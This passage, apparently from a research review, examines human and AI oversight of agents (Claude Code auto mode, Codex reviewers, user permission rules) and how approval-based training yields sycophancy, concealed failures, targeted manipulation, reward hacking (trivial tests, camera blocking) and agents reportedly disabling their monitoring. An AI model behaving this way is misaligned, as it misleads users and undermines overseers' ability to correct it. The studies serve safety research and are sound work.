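| Left the sandbox after the reviewer approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have seen 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox, which requires no judgement, provides most of the protection in this design.

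The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests it is convenient, but is only weak evidence that it is safe, because users also approve dangerous requests. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent went too far. This figure isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83% on real cases, because invented cases may be easier or harder to recognise.

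OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets command results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where job abc123 came from, but the agent's account of its work could also sway it. The two companies have made opposite choices about this risk, and testing both designs on the same cases would be very useful.

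Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox, and that a model that deliberately hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. They do not present the reviewer as a defence against such a model.

### Rules that users write themselves

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask people for their decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two kinds of runtime approval in an experiment with preregistered main analyses. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for,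 such as reading the person's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. Another reviewed only the actions that a language model had selected beforehand as needing approval, and the rest could go ahead. Members of the policy group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

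| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the policy group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between the policy group and the group with the model was less certain, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

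The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most overreach still reached them as a prompt, and they approved two-thirds of those prompts. An "allow" rule permitted only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking anything useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

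The high approval rate is an exploratory finding, and the comparison isn't quite fair. People who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so those who did answer such prompts were more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if policy users had refused every overreach action that reached no prompt, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps a request seems safer when it has already passed a rule the person wrote, but Yan could not test the reason for the difference.

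Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport, which seems harmless, and some travellers are glad to have $12 insurance. Other approvals look more like lapses. Participants in the policy group received 56 prompts about things they had said, before the day began, that the assistant should never do. They approved 24 of these prompts.

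We can learn little from the experiment about how well a model would do as the final reviewer. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half. If it had blocked every action it sent them, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. The day was also a short simulation with nothing at stake. Yan recruited some extra participants for the policy group alone, although the result was similar without them.

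Plain-language rules also have to be matched to an agent's tools. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's description and decides, for instance, whether the tool can delete things. With a "never" rule in place, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending its least confident decisions to the user reduced the share it missed to 11%.

Yan suggests letting people build narrower rules as they go. Someone who keeps approving messages to the same colleague could get the option to allow those messages permanently, while messages to strangers would still need approval.

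### The case for and against AI reviewers

Supporters of AI reviewers argue that a model's attention does not fade, and auto mode's steady catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this. A model also answers quickly at any hour, so an agent can work overnight. For routine commands, the evidence favours a classifier over a user who approves by reflex. It doesn't show that a classifier is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who does examine every action.

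Critics object that these checks are unpredictable. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections in the same way every time. When Yan's classifier read the descriptions of ten difficult tools ten times each, it labeled five of them inconsistently. But a sandbox doesn't check whether a permitted command is wise, and a strict one blocks a lot of useful work. Codex sensibly combines the two, using the sandbox for most actions and the model to judge only the exceptions.

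Errors that the agent and its reviewer share are harder to deal with. The two models usually come from the same company and may have learned the same misconceptions. If an agent wrongly treats a type of file as safe to delete, a similar model may make the same mistake. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic says it may run on the same model as the agent if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separate roles help, because the agent is under pressure to finish the task while the reviewer only has to make one decision. That should reduce mistakes caused by this pressure, but it won't fill gaps in what both models have learned. We can't tell from the published catch rates how much this matters, since neither company compared reviewers from different developers on the same errors.

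A classifier is also likely to let the same kind of action through for everyone who uses it, whereas a thousand distracted engineers reviewing on their own will miss different things. But when developers find the flaw in a classifier, they can correct it for everyone at once.

It's less clear who is responsible for an action that no person approved. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes turning the mode on deliberately and accepting responsibility for what went wrong, but points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. With manual approval, at least a person approved the action, although holding that person responsible is rather unfair if the product required them to make a hundred such decisions a day. An organisation can reduce the confusion by naming someone to choose the classifier's rules and review its record.

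Christiano anticipated the concern that a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. Arbital treats this as a weak constraint because it applies to how often the person steps in, not how often each machine needs help. One person could oversee thousands of machines and stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day.

Current products don't provide that practice automatically. A user of auto mode mostly sees prompts after several refusals, and those cases aren't representative of what the agent does. Reviewing ten randomly chosen actions a day would give a more representative sample, but if one allowed action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see a harmful one only about every 100 days. The rest of the practice would have to come from planted errors.

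### What people still decide

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every Claude plan, but some decisions remain with people. Human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes is only a recommendation, but the software enforces some other checks. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists several:

- Users can write "ask" rules, which still produce a prompt in auto mode.
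- An organisation can require approval for particular connected services, and the makers of some tools can mark them as needing the user's consent.
- The first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders, the user decides whether to allow it.
- By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from approving its own.

Some actions are off limits even with the user's agreement. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the request goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Requests for Codex to operate other applications on the user's computer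 go directly to the user.

Many companies also reserve human review for the finished work. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and check web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the completed pull requests. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning.

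## When a system is trained to win human approval

A catch rate measures how well people catch one particular set of errors. When a system is optimised against the overseer, its errors change, and the old catch rate may no longer apply. In reward-model overoptimisation and the Road Runner failure, the system exploited flaws in a model that stood in for a person. A perfect model of a person would not have those flaws, but it would still reproduce every mistake people make.

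### Selecting what people approve

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a coding agent's bug fixes are correct, 40% are obviously wrong and 10% are plausibly wrong, meaning that they contain an error a busy evaluator usually misses. The developers train the agent so that each kind of fix becomes more or less common in proportion to how often evaluators approve it:

| Kind of fix | Share before training | Approval rate | Share after training |
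|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Obviously wrong | 40% | 10% | 7% |
| Plausibly wrong | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |

Evaluators approve 56% of the original fixes (0.45 + 0.04 + 0.07), so correct fixes make up 0.45/0.56 of the new mix, or about 80%. This is a large improvement, even though the evaluators make many mistakes.

However, the evaluators now approve about 48% of the wrong fixes, up from 22%, although they are no less careful. Training removed most of the obvious errors, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors are plausible ones. Wrong fixes have fallen from 50% of all fixes to 20%, but wrong fixes that the evaluators approve have fallen only from 11% of all fixes to 9.5%. A manager who relied on the old catch rate would expect about 4%.

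Correctness falls only if evaluators approve wrong fixes, on average, more often than correct ones. The next table shows the results of repeating the selection many times. In the last column, evaluators approve 95% of plausibly wrong fixes instead of 70%, perhaps because those fixes look simpler than the correct ones.

| Rounds of selection | Correct fixes (70% of plausibly wrong fixes approved) | Correct fixes (95% approved) |
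|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% |
| 10 | 98% | 74% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 25% |

If reviewers approve 70% of plausibly wrong fixes, repeated selection eventually removes those fixes too. If they approve 95%, the first two rounds still help by removing obviously wrong fixes, but each later round makes plausibly wrong fixes about 6% more common relative to correct ones. Between rounds 2 and 30, correctness falls from 81% to 50% while the overall approval rate rises from 90% to 92.5%, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would think the system was steadily improving.

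Ten rounds of selection produce the same mix of fixes as the best policy under RLHF when the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 0.1, so this amount of selection isn't extreme. But the example assumes that approval rates stay fixed and that training only changes the mix of existing fixes. In practice, evaluators may learn to recognise a common error, and training may find new errors that evaluators approve even more often.

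Approvals from gatekeepers could be an especially weak training signal. In Claude Code, people approved 97% of permission prompts in general and 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If a developer selected actions in proportion to these rates, each round would make dangerous commands only about 11% rarer. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different people.

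### What the evaluator cannot see

More time would help an evaluator find a plausible bug, but some errors aren't visible in what the evaluator sees. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand sometimes moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Evaluators who watched from that camera's angle could not tell the difference.

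Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They call it **partial observability**, meaning that the policy has access to the full situation but the evaluator sees only part of it. In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log of its work. The following version uses invented numbers.

The installation succeeds half of the time. A success is worth +6, a failure with an error message in the log is worth −4, and a failure with no message is worth −5, because the user has to discover the problem later. Not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees no message can't tell whether the agent failed or never tried. If they think there is a 20% chance that it failed, they value a log with no message at −1.

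| Agent's policy | Value as judged by the evaluator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors appear in the log | (6 − 4)/2 = 1 | (6 − 4)/2 = 1 |
| Errors do not appear | (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 | (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 |

Training on this evaluator's judgements favours the silent log, even though it is worse for the user. It would stop doing so only if the evaluator thought a silent log meant failure more than 80% of the time. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the agent switched policies exactly where their theory predicted.

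They also proved a general result. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF leads to the policy with the highest *apparent* value, which is what evaluators believe from the part they see. The gap between the two values is:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one then raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the left side of the equation grows. Evaluators must therefore either overestimate the agent more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome "deceptive inflation". In the installation example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2.

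The other outcome can reduce true value if the agent spends too much effort on making its good work visible, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification." They compare the agent to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the adviser is better informed but the research suffers because they have no time to plan the next steps.

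Neither outcome requires an intention to deceive. The definitions concern only what evaluators believe and how much the policy is really worth.

The theorem assumes that evaluators interpret what they see in a fixed way. If they reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved, apparent and true value would match. An evaluator who learned that this agent's silent logs always meant failure would stop rewarding them, but would need information from outside the logs to learn this.

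Developers could also try to correct for what evaluators don't see, but this can fail even if they know exactly what the evaluators believe. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have reported a failure. No number of comparisons between logs can therefore fully determine how the evaluator would value the two ways of working.

### An experiment with human evaluators

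Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes errors harder for real people to catch. They used two tasks whose correct answers they could check independently:

- **Reading questions.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
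- **Programming problems.** The model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained one policy against a task-specific reward model and another against a general one. The general reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit requests, compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

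Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without being told which was which. They earned more for correct judgements, and the study took 150 hours of their time. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements considerably:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
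| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in problem difficulty can't explain the change. An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two possible answers is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

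The evaluators put similar effort into both versions. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for each. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in programming. The programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), which is unsurprising with ten evaluators.

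Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on the experiment, but their trained policies gave the same answer, A or B, about 98% of the time. They inspected the code and found two serious problems in the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

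First, the policy had rarely seen enough of the story to answer the question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the software cut them to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened versions, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. It therefore couldn't check the argument against the text, and could reward it only for sounding right. Training with this reward model can teach a policy to be convincing but can't teach it to be correct.

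Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

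Chandna and colleagues then put back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, but kept the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but not all of the original pattern. In their summary, they go too far in attributing the pattern entirely to the two problems, since their own test suggests that the choice of model or the reasoning step also mattered.

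Wen stands by the claim that the experiment illustrates unintended deception. Wen argues that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. Withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

This criticism has some merit. In three minutes, the evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of such a passage, so they could not check everything either, but they could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not. The original paper also presents its training as standard practice and mentions neither restriction. The experiment seems to show what can happen when a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one. It gives much less evidence about well-run training.

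Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's remaining errors. Better accuracy doesn't settle the question, because in the bug-fix example evaluators approved a larger share of the errors even though accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. The researchers also did not retrain the policy with the task-specific reward model or on the programming problems. The software shortened about a third of the programming problem descriptions, which is less drastic than in the reading task and may not explain the programming result.

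The evidence that AI systems can persuade people is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

### Ratings from users

Both sides of this dispute studied paid evaluators, or reward models used in place of people. Feedback from a product's users, such as a thumbs-up after an answer, costs the developer almost nothing, arrives continuously, and can contain information that no evaluator has, such as whether the advice worked.

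User ratings are also easier to exploit than evaluators' ratings. A developer can give evaluators instructions, tools and enough time, while a user rates an answer in passing and may have a personal stake in its content. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so training can exploit only the mistakes that evaluators make on average. A user's conversation, however, may reveal who they are and what they want to hear.

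Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

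Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In the booking conversations, the assistant's booking failed, but the user could not see this and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to conceal the failure, much as the theory of partial observability would predict.

In the emotional-support conversations, some simulated users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation. It encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

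A pattern like this is hard to find with average scores. If a model behaves badly with 2% of users and well with the rest, its overall rate of bad behaviour rises by at most two percentage points, and a test that contains no such users won't detect any change. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language and found no difference between the original model and the one trained with such users making up 2% of the total.

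The countermeasures the researchers tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model replaced false claims of success with behaviour that was harder to notice.

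No real users took part. The researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions into the instructions, and they concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The descriptions of the 2% also stated or implied that those people were easily influenced, although the result held when the researchers removed the explicit statements. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn in training to identify and exploit a small group whose ratings reward harm. It can't show how many real users give such ratings, or how easily a system could identify them from their conversations.

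### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more **sycophantic**, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

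The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reasons to use them, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

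OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

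The user trial could not have been an independent check on the ratings, because both measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. The testers instead assessed whether the model behaved as it should, and only they noticed that something was wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

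This case shows that approval can mislead the developer of a widely used product. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Approval training also shouldn't be assumed to explain every failure of oversight. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring and had no satisfying explanation for them.

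### When feedback increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. The best policy under the RLHF objective weights each answer by exp(r/β), so the change in how often the model agrees is:

new rate − old rate = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

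Sycophancy increases when the covariance is positive, which happens when answers that agree with the user receive more weight, on average, than answers that correct the user. Otherwise, sycophancy stays the same or falls.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims beforehand. Suppose training gives agreeing answers 1.5 times as much weight. A model that agreed with a false claim half of the time will then agree 60% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time will only reach about 3%. A model that reliably gets the facts right is therefore fairly well protected, at least until much more optimisation accumulates.

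Strong optimisation (a small β) can also reverse the direction, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones, even if correcting answers have the higher average reward. The same reversal happened in the bug-fix example with 95% approval, where correctness rose for two rounds and then fell.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

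They then applied best-of-n selection to normal answers. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Training on feedback can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy. The 30% to 40% figure may not match real use, because the researchers wrote the mistakes into the questions and told the model which side to take in the first set of answers.

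### Do people actually prefer agreement?

A reward model can favour agreement for a good reason, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate justified agreement from sycophancy by using an AI grader to judge whether each user claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

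They applied it to three sets of human comparisons. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
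| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The last column shows a troubling exception. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, they strongly favoured answers that agreed with them, while the recruited annotators slightly favoured answers that did not.

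Shapira and colleagues conjectured that feedback would be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. The last column fits this idea, but the overall figures don't, since HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their requests, instructions and AI models, so settling the question would require an experiment that varies only who does the rating.

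Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. A small model trained against scoring instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained against instructions that played them down. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

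Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A model can therefore become more sycophantic after release because the product gives it information about the user.

### How much comes from earlier training

Sycophancy may also begin before anyone collects ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They compared each model before and after training on preferences, using three tests that covered factual answers, opinions and personal advice, for nine comparisons in total.

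Sycophancy increased in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model already had at least 92% of its later score after learning to imitate example answers. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a later stage that used rewards a program could check, not human ratings.

This is good evidence against blaming preference training for most of the sycophancy in these models. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models, which had been trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers. The three models could therefore have learned sycophancy that came from preference training by imitating those answers. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none was trained continually on user ratings as part of a popular product.

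The answer also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, mixes how strongly the model favoured that answer to begin with and how far the user's claim shifts it. Suppose a user's claim shifts two models by 3 units of log-odds towards a different answer. A model that favoured its original answer by 2 units will change it, while one that favoured it by 4 will not, even though the claim shifted both by the same amount.

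Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead and the push separately in 13 model versions from five families. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, even models with only initial training gave it weight, and a professor's claim moved them more than one from an unreliable source. When a user objected after the model had answered, those models mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training gave way more often than the model it came from, even when the researchers compared questions on which the models were equally firm.

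This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' factual test, in which models with only their initial training often abandoned correct answers. The difference may come from the objections. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful ones, with arguments and citations, while for this comparison Yao and colleagues used only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A model that gives weight to claims in general could well respond to an argument but not to a plain objection.

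These studies do not rule out the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. Preference training needs a mixture of answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, and earlier training supplies that mixture. Whether sycophancy then rises depends on which answers people reward. That could explain why the effect was small and inconsistent in the open models but large enough in GPT-4o for OpenAI to withdraw an update within days.

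## Training designs that reduce the incentive to mislead

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update because users noticed the flattery. Other ways of misleading people are harder to notice, so it would be better if training did not reward them. One proposal is to reward an agent for steps that look sensible in advance, regardless of the results they later produce.

### Approving actions instead of results

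Christiano proposed **approval-directed agents** in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. An approval-directed chess program would play the move its overseer thinks is best, even if it had worked out that a different move wins.

An agent that pursues results may achieve them in ways nobody anticipated, such as hiding a failure from the person who would have reported it. An approval-directed agent has no reason to hide the failure unless the overseer would rate the hiding itself highly. Christiano accepted that overseers may overrate an action because they don't understand it.

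The overseer's ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates the detour at 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, because it is only slightly slower, the agent takes the detour.

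### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It addresses **multi-step reward hacking**, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer would reject, using several actions that would not have earned the reward separately.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the preparation because it passes credit back from later rewards to earlier actions. MONA replaces that credit with a forecast:

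Ordinary training: credit for a step = its own reward + later rewards

MONA: credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a new feature, then writes the feature. An evaluator rates the tests from 0 to 1, and the code earns a reward equal to the share of those tests it passes. These numbers are invented:

| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests | Reward for the code | Total | Share of independent tests the code passes |
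|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Trivial | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 20% |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step, writing the code, so easy that the total reward is higher. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for choosing tests is 0.8 for thorough ones or 0.6 for trivial ones, so training favours thorough tests. The agent then writes the best code it can for the tests it has.

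The evaluator only has to judge that trivial tests look worse than thorough ones, without realising that they are a way to cheat. A developer using ordinary training could also fix this example by multiplying the rating of the tests by more than 1.5, but would first have to discover the problem and estimate how much the agent gained from it.

### What the tests found

Farquhar and colleagues tried this coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. A second model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, it might test a counting function only on an empty list, then write code that always returns zero. This agent earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on good tests that the researchers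 had kept out of training. This pattern appeared over ten training runs of each method.

The set-up favoured cheating in some ways. The test rating had only a tenth of the weight of the code reward, so ordinary training gave the model little incentive to maintain test quality. The researchers also told the model that it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement during training.

It is less obvious why the model trained with MONA avoided easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, thought the rating model probably gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later cheat, but something else still has to make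 the honest step more attractive.

In a second task, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. After ordinary training, the agent's decisions depended on nationality even though its summaries did not mention it. With MONA training, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the agent scored about as well as possible without that information.

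The third task was a small grid world in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in two. With accurate forecasts from the overseer, an agent that looked only one step ahead learned to push in one box. When the researchers let it optimise over enough steps, it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of look-ahead lengths. Lindner described random errors as fairly benign, and real overseers are likely to repeat the same mistakes.

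A fourth task, an auction between two agents, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled into it, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the grid world. In the original team's released data for a neural-network agent, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. This confirms the published comparison but is not an independent replication, because Heath did not repeat the full training. In smaller experiments, Heath replaced the exact forecasts with ones from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact forecasts.

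Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes has little opportunity to cheat. It is therefore still unclear whether MONA works with forecasts that an overseer could realistically provide.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

MONA doesn't limit an agent to what its overseer could do alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts correctly predict how well an expert would do after each step, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. An agent could plausibly exceed its overseer's abilities outside the theorem too, since people can often recognise a good idea they would not have thought of. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, which are much easier to judge than to invent.

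MONA ignores rewards the overseer did not foresee, which blocks unexpected cheats but also good ideas whose merit the overseer misses. Suppose the coding agent can patch a fault quickly or reorganise the program so that later changes become easier. If the overseer forecasts a value of 0.6 for the patch and 0.4 for the reorganisation, MONA trains the agent to patch, even if the reorganisation would have been worth 0.9. Under ordinary training, the agent could learn that higher value from the later rewards.

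Farquhar and colleagues compare this to "Move 37" from the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which first looked like a blunder but later proved brilliant. They think MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because commentators seemed to understand the move once they had seen it. He proposed training a Go program with forecasts from a good amateur to measure how far it could surpass that player.

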